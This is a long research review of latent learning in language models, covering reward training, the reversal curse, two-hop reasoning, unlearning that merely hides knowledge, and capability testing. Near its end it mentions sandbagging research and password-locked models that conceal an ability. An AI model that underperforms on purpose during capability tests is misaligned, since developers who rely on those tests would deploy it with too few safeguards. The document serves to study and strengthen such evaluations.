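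The gains without reward are larger, especially for the Llama models, but they may reflect unusually low starting scores. On MATH-500, Llama 8B rose from 18.6% to 26.8% after unrewarded training, and Llama 3B rose from 26.2% to 36.6%. Shao and colleagues had measured 36.8% for both models with no extra training. The two groups used different prompts and settings, which can greatly affect scores. Wu and colleagues, for example, found that putting the official chat format around a question sharply lowered the scores of Qwen base models. If a model starts out answering in an unsuitable form, a little practice may correct this without improving its mathematics.

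The unrewarded stage may also contain a hidden reward, just as the rats' empty mazes may have. Making every response more likely by the same amount would have no effect on average, since the probabilities have to add up to 1. But the objective divides by the length of each response, which gives the tokens in short responses more weight. Ignoring sampling noise, the first update works out as

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\right]$$

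which is the update that a reward for short responses would produce. The models had at most 3,072 tokens for each response, so writing less could help a model that tended to ramble past the limit. Whether this accounts for any of the gains is unknown, but repeating the experiment without dividing by length would be an easy test.

Xiong and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why exploration helps. It assumes that the model writing the responses already favours better tokens more strongly than the reference copy does. Training then amplifies this preference, much as a meal amplified the rats' slight preference for the true path in MacCorquodale and Meehl's account. However, the model and its reference copy are normally identical at the start of training. In that case the theorem's formula leaves the model unchanged, so the theorem can't explain how the improvement begins.

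Their results on operating websites and phone apps are mixed. On one website test, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 56.7% of steps before training, 81.3% after unrewarded training, 73.9% with rewards throughout and 87.1% on the staged schedule. The staged schedule's advantage here is much bigger than any in mathematics. But the 7-billion-parameter version started at 84.2%, and neither schedule improved on this.

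The design also lacks a naive control, since all the models had already learned some mathematics in pretraining and their developers' post-training. A rat in an empty maze finds out where the walls are, while these models saw only the problems and their own ungraded answers. If their mathematics did improve, the experiment would be an example of uncovering an ability without a reward, but most of the learning behind that ability would have happened earlier, in pretraining.

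### Findings that would decide it

Part of the disagreement is about how rarely a model can succeed before reward training and still count as having the ability. Suppose a problem takes 10 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If reward training makes each step 95% reliable, the model succeeds about 60% of the time. On a similar problem with 20 steps, the base model succeeds about once in a million attempts and the trained model about 36% of the time. Training improved the steps equally in both cases. But in a few thousand attempts, the base model would probably solve the first problem at least once and never solve the second, so training would seem to have uncovered the first ability and built the second.

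For this reason, no finite number of failures can prove that a base model lacks an ability, but enough failures can show that the ability is too rare to matter in practice. The strongest evidence that reward training builds abilities would be a trained model that often solves newly written problems, with answers nobody could guess, after the base model has failed 10,000 times with good prompts. That many failures would put the base model's success rate below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. The trained model's lead should also persist as the number of attempts grows, as it did after distillation.

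Reward training would be better explained as uncovering abilities if prompts or sampling methods could raise a base model's single-attempt score on new, difficult problems to the trained model's level. Zhang and colleagues' attempts to do this on the AIME fell well short, which counts against the strongest version of this view. Researchers should also track results on individual problems, because total scores combine several effects. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends separating three of these effects: keeping rare solutions, making reliable ones more frequent and discovering new ones.

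The evidence so far suggests that short runs of reward training mostly make existing solutions more frequent, while longer or better-targeted runs can add new ones. This evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and Shao and colleagues limited their conclusion to the amounts of computing that open projects use. Leading developers can run far more reward training, which gives each new success more chances to lead to another.

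A more direct test would vary what a model learns in pretraining and keep the reward training the same. Mao and colleagues did this by comparing stages of one model's development, but those stages differ in many ways at once. Researchers can isolate the effect of one subject by filtering it out of the pretraining data.

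## What models fail to learn when no task asks for it

A model can fail to answer a question even though its training text contained the answer. Lampinen and colleagues, who compared language models with rats in a maze, argue that such failures are common because neural networks mostly lack latent learning. In their view, a network that stores information in its parameters learns only what the current task requires. It later uses that information only if a new task requires it in a similar way or contains cues associated with it.

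Lampinen and colleagues' claim is about specific pieces of information, such as a fact stated in one document or the position of an object in one maze. They accept that networks learn general skills and apply them to new material, so their claim does not contradict the evidence that models learn translation and arithmetic from pretraining on text.

### Who taught Aristotle?

In their formal sketch, Lampinen and colleagues write a document, a question about it and the answer as $[x, t, f(x,t)]$. Someone could have asked a different question, $t'$, about the same document. The model has learned from other examples how to answer questions like $t'$, but it has never had to answer $t'$ about this document. They predict how well it will do so in four conditions.

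| Document in the prompt | Question | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| "Plato taught Aristotle" | Who did Plato teach? | Correct |
| None | Who did Plato teach? | Correct |
| "Plato taught Aristotle" | Who taught Aristotle? | Correct |
| None | Who taught Aristotle? | Wrong |

If the model can answer the forward question without the document, it has stored the fact. If it can answer the reversed question with the document, it knows how to reverse a fact. It fails only when it has to reverse a fact that it has stored in its parameters. (A real model would get this example right, because many texts say that Aristotle was Plato's pupil. The example stands for facts that the training text gives in only one order.)

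The training objective helps to explain the prediction. When a model trains on "Plato taught Aristotle", it learns to give "Aristotle" a high probability after "Plato taught". Nothing in that sentence trains it to produce "Plato" from a mention of Aristotle. In principle, the forward probabilities are enough to work out the answer by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{Plato} \mid \text{Aristotle}) = \frac{P(\text{Aristotle} \mid \text{Plato})\,P(\text{Plato})}{\sum_{x} P(\text{Aristotle} \mid x)\,P(x)}$$

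$P(\text{Aristotle} \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to Aristotle as the pupil of teacher $x$, and $P(x)$ is how likely $x$ is to be the teacher before the pupil is known. The sum covers every possible teacher, and nothing in ordinary training makes a model go through them all before it answers.

### The reversal curse

The best-known evidence for this kind of failure predates the theory and comes from *The Reversal Curse* (2023), in which Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. They wrote 30 facts with the description first and 30 with the name first, and worded each in 30 ways. Given a description, the model supplied the right name 96.7% of the time if the description had come first in training, but never if the name had come first. In the second case, it gave the right name no higher probability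 than a randomly chosen one. Adding other facts in both orders, to teach the model that facts can be reversed, did not help.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given one of those parents, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text, and later training may have taught it not to discuss private individuals. But base models without that later training showed the same gap. Models could easily reverse a fact that was in the prompt.

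More text does not necessarily remove the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that most facts are rare even in trillions of tokens, so many will appear in only one order. They reduced the problem by also training models on reversed text, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact.

### Codes, reversals and mazes

Lampinen and colleagues wanted to show that the reversal curse is one case of a more general problem. In their *codebooks* test, they trained a network on 4,096 codes that each replace 40 symbols with others. The training data included the full definition of each code and many messages encoded with it. For some codes, they left certain symbols out of all the messages, so those symbols appeared only in the definitions. The trained network could reproduce the definitions, and it could encode the missing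 symbols when the definition was in the prompt. Without the definition, its accuracy on them was close to zero.

A second network learned 20,000 invented facts about 1,000 entities, along with the reversals of 19,800 of those facts. One in eight training documents could show a fact and its reversal together. The network's accuracy on the 200 reversals left out of training was also close to zero.

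Results were less clear-cut on the *semantic structure* test, which uses made-up words arranged in categories, like animals in a biology textbook. The network did fairly well, even on reversals, when it could rely on association. For example, a network trained on text that never mentions eagles' wings can still guess that eagles have them if the text describes eagles much like other birds. Its scores fell when the researchers chose wrong answers with the same associations as the right one. A correct answer that isn't stated directly in the training text is therefore weak evidence that a model inferred it from a particular fact.

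The maze test resembles Spence and Lippitt's experiment, in which rats that had been neither hungry nor thirsty later went to food or water. Each maze contained 20 objects, and the agent could see only the squares near it. During training, 15 objects served as goals and the agent only passed the other five, which were different in each maze. One version of the agent learned by reward, and the other by imitating the best routes. Both found the trained goals much more reliably than the objects they had only passed. They still found some of the passed objects, because an agent can find some objects just by exploring. Training also required the agents to reproduce or predict what they saw, so inattention doesn't explain the difference.

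These tests are stricter than Blodgett's, because his rats had already eaten once in the maze before the run that revealed their learning, while the networks had no training on the new question or goal. The results show only that the networks can't use the information immediately. A network that fails at first might still learn the new goal faster than one that has never been in the maze, which would count as savings from the earlier training.

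### Putting the experience back in context

If a model can reverse a fact in its prompt but not one stored in its parameters, one solution is *retrieval*, which finds stored documents or records of past episodes and adds them to the model's context. Lampinen and colleagues compare retrieval to episodic memory, the memory of particular events. Episodic memory depends heavily on the hippocampus, but some forms of latent learning in animals may not need that brain region.

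The researchers gave their networks relevant past episodes during both training and testing, usually mixed with irrelevant ones. Accuracy on the missing code symbols and reversals rose from near zero to a high level. The maze agents also found the untrained objects more often but were still far from perfect. These agents had to use the old episode to plan a long series of moves, which is harder than copying a fact. The benefit was small in the semantic structure test.

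The improvement seems to have come from the relevant information itself, since neither retrieving irrelevant documents nor training on larger batches of examples produced it.

The models also had to learn to use the information in their context. Some of the ordinary training documents taught the networks to use one part of a text to complete another, for example by stating a fact and then its reverse. When Lampinen and colleagues removed these documents, networks with retrieval got only about 12% of the missing reversals and 6% of the missing code symbols right. A maze agent with retrieval also failed to find the untrained objects when each training episode had only one goal, which gave it no practice at using what it had seen earlier in the episode.

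The retrieval was also unrealistically good. An *oracle*, a procedure with advance information about which episodes are relevant, chose what to put in context. In the imitation version of the maze, it picked only episodes from the same maze that included the goal object and started near the agent. A real system has to find the useful record among millions. This is easy if the question and the record share an unusual name, but harder if connecting them takes some reasoning. The experiments show what a network could do when given the right memory, but they don't measure how often it would find that memory itself.

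### Changing the training instead

Researchers can also try to make facts reversible during training. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared ordinary next-token training with training the model to fill in hidden words. Ordinary training gave reversal scores near 0%. On fictional celebrities, a model that could use the words on both sides of a gap scored 86.4%. A next-token model trained on a copy of each sentence with gaps, followed by the full sentence, scored 45.0%.

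These methods worked because they turned the reversed question into a training task. When Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid the name that the reversed question would later ask for, accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run this test. The models' internal activity also suggested that they stored a fact and its reverse separately. The researchers looked only for linear connections between the two, so a more complicated link is possible.

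A result from Berkeley is harder to explain this way. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. These sentences contain no information about Alice's husband, yet they raised a 1-billion-parameter model's reversal score from near zero to 50%. Ma and colleagues also proved that the method works in a one-layer network. When trained on forward facts alone, the network gives every candidate name the same score, but adding the identity sentences makes the right name score highest. The proof assumes that the network already represents "wife" as the opposite of "husband", which pretraining might teach.

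A model can learn a reversal it has never practised if the rest of its training encourages a suitable internal representation, so the reversal curse is not a fixed limit of next-token prediction. But the researchers had to add sentences to encourage that representation, and half the reversals still failed.

### Facts that models do combine

Other experiments, on *out-of-context reasoning*, appear to show the latent learning that Lampinen and colleagues find missing. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines the term as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning is not in the context window.

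In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and a place called only "City 50337". One training example might give its distance from Sydney as 16,900 km. The place was Paris, but none of the examples included that fact, and every known city was at least 2,000 km away. Across five hidden cities, the fine-tuned models named the correct city 56% of the time. They also gave a 57% probability to the correct local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. In another task, models trained on input-output pairs from simple functions could often write down the function and work backwards from an output to an input.

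GPT-3.5 did worse when Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them, and did not let it write out any reasoning. The comparison is uneven because fine-tuning used thousands of examples per city, but it shows that information in context is not always easier to use than information in the parameters.

These results conflict with Lampinen's claim less than they seem to. A model that represents City 50337 as Paris can predict thousands of distances using geography it already knows, so identifying the city lowers the training loss even though training never requires its name. But if the composer's name always comes before *Abyssal Melodies* in the training data, learning to get from the title to the composer doesn't lower the loss. Treutlein and colleagues similarly suggest that their models could invert functions because the functions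 were simple and pretraining had taught the models about inversion, whereas the reversal curse concerns arbitrary links between new names.

Lampinen and colleagues address a different example, in which a model was trained on separate statements that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. The model sometimes answered in German when told to respond as Latent's AI. The researchers suggest that a chain of associations could produce this, and note that success rates in such studies are usually low. *Out-of-Context Abduction (2025)* cites another finding that models can describe a behaviour they have been fine-tuned to show. In this case too, the training task required what the model later reported.

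### Two facts, one answer

Associations are easier to rule out when a model has to combine two facts that mean nothing on their own. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught four models invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models had practised such questions on 450 other couples. On 243 new couples, they recalled the separate facts and could usually combine them if they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

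One possible reason is that a network runs its layers in order. If it stores the marriage in a later layer than the birthplace, it identifies the spouse too late to look up where she was born. But this ordering problem alone would still leave about half of the questions answerable if facts are spread evenly across the layers. Balesni and colleagues also forced one model to store the facts in the right order, and it still failed.

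But models succeeded when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt. They also often succeeded when one fact came from pretraining. For example, a model taught that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a likely reason by training small networks from scratch. The networks could combine new pairs of facts only if the second fact had served as the second step in other combinations during training. If that fact had appeared only by itself, the network's upper layers had learned to output the answer but not to look it up from an intermediate result. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, report a similar failure. Their specially designed networks overcame it when trained to predict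 only the answers, but when one was trained to predict every token, as language models are, its accuracy rose and then declined.

Facts from pretraining have an advantage over facts changed by fine-tuning because people use them in many ways. A text about Python's creator may mention him in connection with other languages, employers and countries. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, measured this advantage in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models correctly combined 51% to 54% of pairs of facts they already knew. After fine-tuning changed the first fact in a pair, for example by giving someone a new nationality, they correctly answered only about 30% of the questions that depended on it, such as who leads that person's country.

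Shi traced the failure to how the model stored the new fact. Fine-tuning had taught it to say "Japan", but in its middle layers the activity for "the country she is a citizen of" still resembled the activity for the old country. Replacing the phrase's activity with the model's own activity for "Japan" raised accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions from 21–28% to about 55% in one of the models. Shi then added a training term that makes the phrase produce the right activity, and the three models answered 62% to 71% of the questions correctly without training on any two-step questions. Like the identity sentences, this method prepares a fact for a use that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't require.

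Leading models are getting better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) had models immediately answer questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Claude Opus 4 got 31% of two-step questions and 7% of three-step questions right, while the newer Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%. The experiment used facts that models know from pretraining, so it doesn't show that they could do the same with a fact stated once.

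Smaller models can fail even when the prompt contains all the facts. *Physics of Language Models (2026)* gave models three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asked for a birth year that took two steps to work out. Only models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of irrelevant text to the prompt removed most of that advantage.

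Lampinen's claim holds up best for arbitrary facts that a model has met in only one form and must use in another without writing anything down. It is too strong as a general statement about networks. They do learn things that nobody asks for, mostly when those things help with the training task or when training has already used similar information in the way a later question requires.

### Stored facts and what testers see

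A large share of models' errors involve facts they have stored but can't use. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it within its original passage, and as known only if the model could also answer questions about it in both directions and in different wordings. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but did not know 26% to 34% of them without reasoning first. When models trained to reason did so before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not stored.

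GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reasoning reduced this gap from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than the others. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have learned the link in both directions but struggle to recall it. However, the models may have learned it in only one direction. A multiple-choice question supplies the missing name, so a model can start from each option and check it in the direction it learned. Written reasoning may help in the same way, by letting a model list candidates and test them. Under either explanation, testing only immediate answers will underestimate what a model can work out from its parameters.

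Tools can let a model answer questions that it fails in a closed-book test. Suppose a model has trained on a program's release notes, which list the flaws fixed in each version. It might be able to say what version 4.2 fixed but not which version fixed a particular flaw. If it can search the notes, or if its context is long enough to hold them all, the second question becomes easy, even though the model has no new parameters or training. A low closed-book score is therefore a poor guide to what the same model could do in a product that gives it search and files, and developers' official tests need to allow for this.

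A tester who gives a model documents also needs a comparison, because the documents may supply knowledge that the model never had. Testing with irrelevant documents of the same length would show whether the content matters. Testing with documents on a similar subject that the model could not have trained on would show how much of the gain comes from reading alone. If the model does equally well with those, its stored knowledge probably contributed little, though the model and documents together still have the ability.

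A model's failure with the right document in its prompt is also inconclusive. Lampinen's networks gained little from retrieval until their training included practice at using context, so a model that gains little from documents might gain much more after further training.

Removing dangerous facts from the training text has a related weakness, because a model may infer them from hints left in other documents. Treutlein and colleagues used hidden cities to represent such deleted facts. They thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to piece together anything complicated enough to be dangerous, but their GPT-4 models did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both. A developer who relies on deletion should therefore test whether the model can produce the deleted fact, including with written reasoning and with the remaining documents in context.

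## Telling an uncovered ability from a newly taught one

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the model that got three of twenty chemistry questions right, and it now gets sixteen. The training examples may have taught it chemistry or brought out chemistry it had learned in pretraining. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains that the difference matters for safety because people with few resources may be able to bring out an existing ability with a little data and computing, whereas teaching a missing one takes more of both.

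According to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), training on demonstrations or on rewards can either uncover an ability or create one, so the type of training doesn't show which happened.

### Savings

Animal researchers dealt with this problem by comparing experienced animals with naive controls. For example, Haney's controls were rats in an alley without dead ends, and Zhong and colleagues' controls were mice that ran past gratings.

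The result of such a comparison can be written as a ratio. If $N$ is the number of training examples that a learner needs to reach a set score, then

$$\text{savings} = \frac{N_{\text{naive}} - N_{\text{exposed}}}{N_{\text{naive}}}$$

Suppose two models differ only in that one had chemistry in its pretraining text. Both score 15% on a chemistry test, and each is then trained until it scores 70%. If the model that saw chemistry needs 500 training examples and the other needs 4,000, the savings are 3,500/4,000, or 87.5%. If both need 4,000, the chemistry text in pretraining did not help.

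Savings of 87.5% don't show that the exposed model could already do the chemistry, since it still needed 500 examples. If it had needed only five, the better explanation would be that training uncovered an ability it already had.

The comparison works best when both models start from the same score, because a 20-point gain from 30% may not mean the same as a 20-point gain from 60%. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares models with nearly identical starting accuracy.

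Relearning speed is hard to interpret without a control. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) measures how well a model has forgotten something by how quickly the model relearns it. This can rank models, but Deeb and Roger (2024) object in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that there is no reliable baseline. If a model recovers a fact after 50 steps, that number alone doesn't show whether the fact was hidden or gone.

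### Finding a naive control

A frontier model has no ready-made naive control. Its pretraining text covers nearly every subject, and *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) argues that a pretrained model probably has some ability relevant to a new task. Repeating the pretraining without one subject would cost about as much as the original model. The same network with random parameters is easy to get, but it would have to learn language before it could learn chemistry, so almost any pretrained model would show large savings compared with it.

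Researchers can use several substitutes, each with its own weakness.

| Substitute | What stays the same | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A model pretrained on text without the subject | Architecture and amount of training | Requires another pretraining run, and no filter is perfect |
| An earlier version of the same model | Architecture and much of the text | Has less general skill as well as less of the subject |
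| A smaller model of the same family | Text and training method | May learn everything more slowly |
| An unrelated task of equal difficulty, given to the same model | The model | Equal difficulty is hard to establish |

Combining two substitutes can correct for some of these weaknesses. Suppose a large model needs 500 chemistry examples and a small one needs 4,000, so the large model learns eight times as fast. The tester then teaches both an invented subject, such as rules for combining imaginary substances, and the large model needs 1,000 examples while the small one needs 4,000. The large model is evidently four times as fast at learning something neither has seen, so only the remaining factor of two is specific to chemistry.

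Comparisons with earlier versions of a model need the same correction. Mao and colleagues trained versions of OLMo from throughout its development, and the earliest barely improved even when rewarded for correct answers, while later ones improved a lot. An early version may therefore learn chemistry slowly because it learns everything slowly.

One control model may also be unrepresentative. According to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, models of the same size can solve a task reliably or fail it entirely, depending on their random starting parameters. A careful comparison would use several controls, which multiplies the compute needed.

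### Models that never read about a subject

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether leaving dangerous material out of pretraining would make openly released models safer. Its models are of the kind in the table's first row. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed documents likely to contain biological knowledge that could be misused.

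The stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. In the final stage, a milder version used a classifier to check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Training for the filtered models repeated some text to reach the 550 billion tokens, so a shorter training run can't explain their results.

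The filtered models had much less knowledge of the target material and showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology. On a test that scored each possible answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives, they did no better than chance. But they did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Evidently they could process the questions and use the information, so their low scores came from missing knowledge.

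O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models lasted through all 10,000 steps. A few hundred steps or fewer had been enough to undo earlier safeguards that developers added after pretraining.

Another of their comparisons is more useful for telling hidden knowledge from missing knowledge. They applied *circuit breaking*, a kind of training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it deals with a chosen subject, to the unfiltered model. This model also scored low, but it had been trained on the material. The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of model on ordinary encyclopedia articles that were not about the target subject. The circuit-broken model's scores quickly recovered, while the filtered models did not improve. Since the articles could not have taught the circuit-broken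 model the subject, it must still have had the knowledge.

The filtered models are imperfect controls. The filter was deliberately broad and also removed harmless biology, which may account for some of the unfiltered model's advantage. Pretraining was also about 1,800 times as long as the later training, so a determined developer might still close the gap by training longer. Finally, the result concerns factual knowledge. A skill such as programming is learned from so many kinds of text that it would be hard to filter out without damaging much else.

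### Knowledge that returns after unlearning

*Unlearning* is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. It gives researchers another way to study hidden knowledge, because they know the model once had this knowledge. But retraining the model on the same facts may simply teach it those facts again.

Deeb and Roger avoided this by using facts that cannot be worked out from one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events. They applied unlearning methods to the Llama 3 8B model, then retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. For knowledge from pretraining, the retrained model reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining, so unlearning had hidden most of the facts rather than removed them.

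The ratio somewhat overstates the recovery because it includes points from guessing. If the original model gets 75% on four-choice questions and the unlearned one gets 66%, the ratio is 88%. But guessing would give 25%, so the unlearned model has recovered 41 of the 50 points above guessing, or 82%.

Deeb and Roger also ran a naive control, using random birthdays for invented people. They took a model that had never learned any of the birthdays, trained it on some, and tested it on the rest. Its best score was 31.2%, so training on some birthdays taught it little about the others. This control doesn't fully cover the historical events, since a model might guess some of those dates from general knowledge.

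Invented facts make the cleanest control, but models may store them differently from facts learned in pretraining. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, two of the three methods kept the recovery ratio below 35%. A researcher who tested only invented facts would have greatly overestimated how well these methods remove knowledge from pretraining.

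This design can't test a skill, because practice on some multiplication problems helps with others. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used a comparison closer to Haney's. They trained one small model on English text and all four operations of arithmetic. A control model got extra English text in place of multiplication and division. They then trained the first model to copy the control's outputs until the two behaved almost identically, including on multiplication and division. When both models were later trained on those operations, the first model learned them much faster than the control. They got the same result in an experiment with English and Korean, using models with 100 million parameters.

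Copying might itself have made the first model a faster learner. To check, Lee and colleagues had a network with random starting parameters copy the control in the same way, and it learned at about the control's speed. Past exposure therefore best explains the difference. The experiment also shows that two models can give the same ordinary answers while one has much more latent ability, so testing those answers could not have distinguished them.

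The same paper suggests a less compute-intensive way to make a naive control. After unlearning, the researchers added noise to a model's parameters and trained it to recover the outputs it gave before the noise. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. This took 60% to 80% of the compute that retraining did, which is still a lot for a frontier model.

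Other experiments also indicate that unlearning often only hides knowledge. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, almost completely restored performance by training on unrelated data. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found that training on retained or unrelated texts also restored the knowledge, though more slowly than training on the forgotten texts. The slower recoveries are better evidence that the knowledge was still there, because the forgotten texts could have taught it to the model again. Xu and colleagues also found that brief retraining sometimes failed, mostly after repeated unlearning had badly damaged the whole model.

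Some unlearning methods are harder to reverse. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a model answered none of 20 questions about one topic correctly after unlearning, and training on some of the answers brought back little beyond those answers. The knowledge may have been gone. But recovery can also fail because of the training settings. In one comparison in *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), a standard optimizer recovered nothing from any model, and learning rates that were too high ruined the models.

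A positive control would help researchers interpret such failures. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models that reveal an ability only when given a password. If a training recipe brings out an ability that researchers know is there, its failure on another model is stronger evidence that the other model lacks the ability.

### Fast learners and familiar formats

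A capable model might learn a new subject from a few examples without having known it before, as happens in image recognition. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tests a relearning method on networks retrained without one class of images and on networks that had learned the class and then unlearned it. The retrained networks initially scored 0% on that class. After relearning on one dataset, they typically reached about 66%, while the unlearned networks typically reached about 99%. On another dataset, the figures were much closer, at about 85% and 93%. Without the retrained networks for comparison, readers could have mistaken all of the recovery for a sign of hidden knowledge.

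*UNO* (2025) made a similar comparison with image generators. On celebrity faces, every unlearned model regained more of the forgotten class than a model retrained without it, but on handwritten digits every unlearned model regained less. The size of a recovery is therefore hard to interpret without a control trained on the same data. For a language model, a filtered model of the same size is the best control for general learning speed, and an invented task of equal difficulty is the most practical one.

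A model may also learn quickly because the examples show it what kind of answer is expected. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a model that had learned about 200 invented authors and then unlearned ten of them. When asked for the full name of an author born in a given place on a given date, the model no longer gave the names of those ten. The researchers retrained it either on other questions about the ten authors or on full-name questions about different authors. The full-name questions brought back more of the missing names, although they contained none of them. In one case, they did so within a few training steps, while the other questions about the ten authors recovered nothing.

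The retraining format mattered a great deal, but it can't have supplied the names, so the model must still have stored them. The result mainly shows that a failed recovery doesn't prove the knowledge is gone. A tester who had retrained the model on the right subject but in the wrong format might have concluded that it had forgotten the names.

Multiple-choice tests have the opposite problem, because a model can improve on them without knowing more. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original version of their biology test. When they trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, the models' scores often rose. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit clues in the questions.

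Both models in a savings comparison should therefore practise the answer format on unrelated material before the tester starts counting examples. The tester should also check the result in a second format, preferably one that doesn't show the possible answers. If the savings disappear in the second format, they probably came from the first.

### How much information the training supplied

Donoway and colleagues propose a measurement that doesn't require a naive model. They record the model's loss on each training example just before it learns from that example, then subtract the loss it would have on the same number of new examples once training is over:

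$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n\,L_{\text{final}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, and $L_{\text{final}}$ is the trained model's average loss on new examples. The result, called the *excess description length*, estimates how much useful information the model absorbed. If the losses on four examples are 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and the final average is 0.5, the estimate is 5 − 4 × 0.5 = 3 bits. If the answers are assigned at random, the model should absorb almost no useful information, because memorising them doesn't help with new examples.

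If a model already has an ability, a few examples should be enough to indicate that it should use it, and each further example should add less information. If the model instead has to learn several components before it can do the task, the information it absorbs per example may rise at first. Learning the answer format can distort this pattern early in training, so Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring the loss only on the answer.

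*Bits That Count*, the companion paper, reports that a single example can often unlock a large part of a model's best performance, while teaching a new ability to a similar level takes orders of magnitude more information. The strongest evidence comes from a savings experiment, with the savings measured in bits. Teaching models a skill such as multiplication beforehand reduced the information needed for the later task by a factor of about 10 to 100.

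Limiting the number of parameters that can change also limits what training can teach. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. A hundred 32-bit numbers can hold at most 3,200 bits, or about 400 characters of plain text. That is too little to hold knowledge of a subject like chemistry, so most of the ability the model shows after training must come from the parameters that didn't change.

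A small amount of information doesn't prove that the model could already do the task, because a simple new rule also takes few bits to teach. The measured amount depends on the training method, and Donoway and colleagues have so far worked out the theory only for training on examples with given answers, not for training by reward.

In one of their experiments with random rewards, Mao and colleagues also replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens, but kept an instruction to solve the problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on its own line. A version of OLMo that began at 20.5% on real problems reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The training contained no problems to learn from, so the model must already have had much of the necessary arithmetic. But the instruction also specified how to lay out an answer,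 and some of the gain could come from that. Marking the original model's answers by hand, ignoring their layout, would show how much of the gain was due to layout.

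## What a capability test before release can show

Researchers need control models and repeated training runs to tell whether fine-tuning uncovered an ability or taught it. A developer deciding whether to release a model often doesn't need to make this distinction. If an outsider could get the model to help with hacking after an afternoon of fine-tuning, the developer needs to know that, even if the fine-tuning is what teaches the skill.

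*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers' safety plans widely use tests of dangerous capabilities as triggers for safeguards. A model that scores below its real ability may therefore be released with too few of them.

### Why a score is a lower bound

Suppose a tester asks a model to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. If the exploit works, the model can write one at least some of the time. If it doesn't, the model might still succeed with a better prompt, more time or a debugging tool. A test score is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability.

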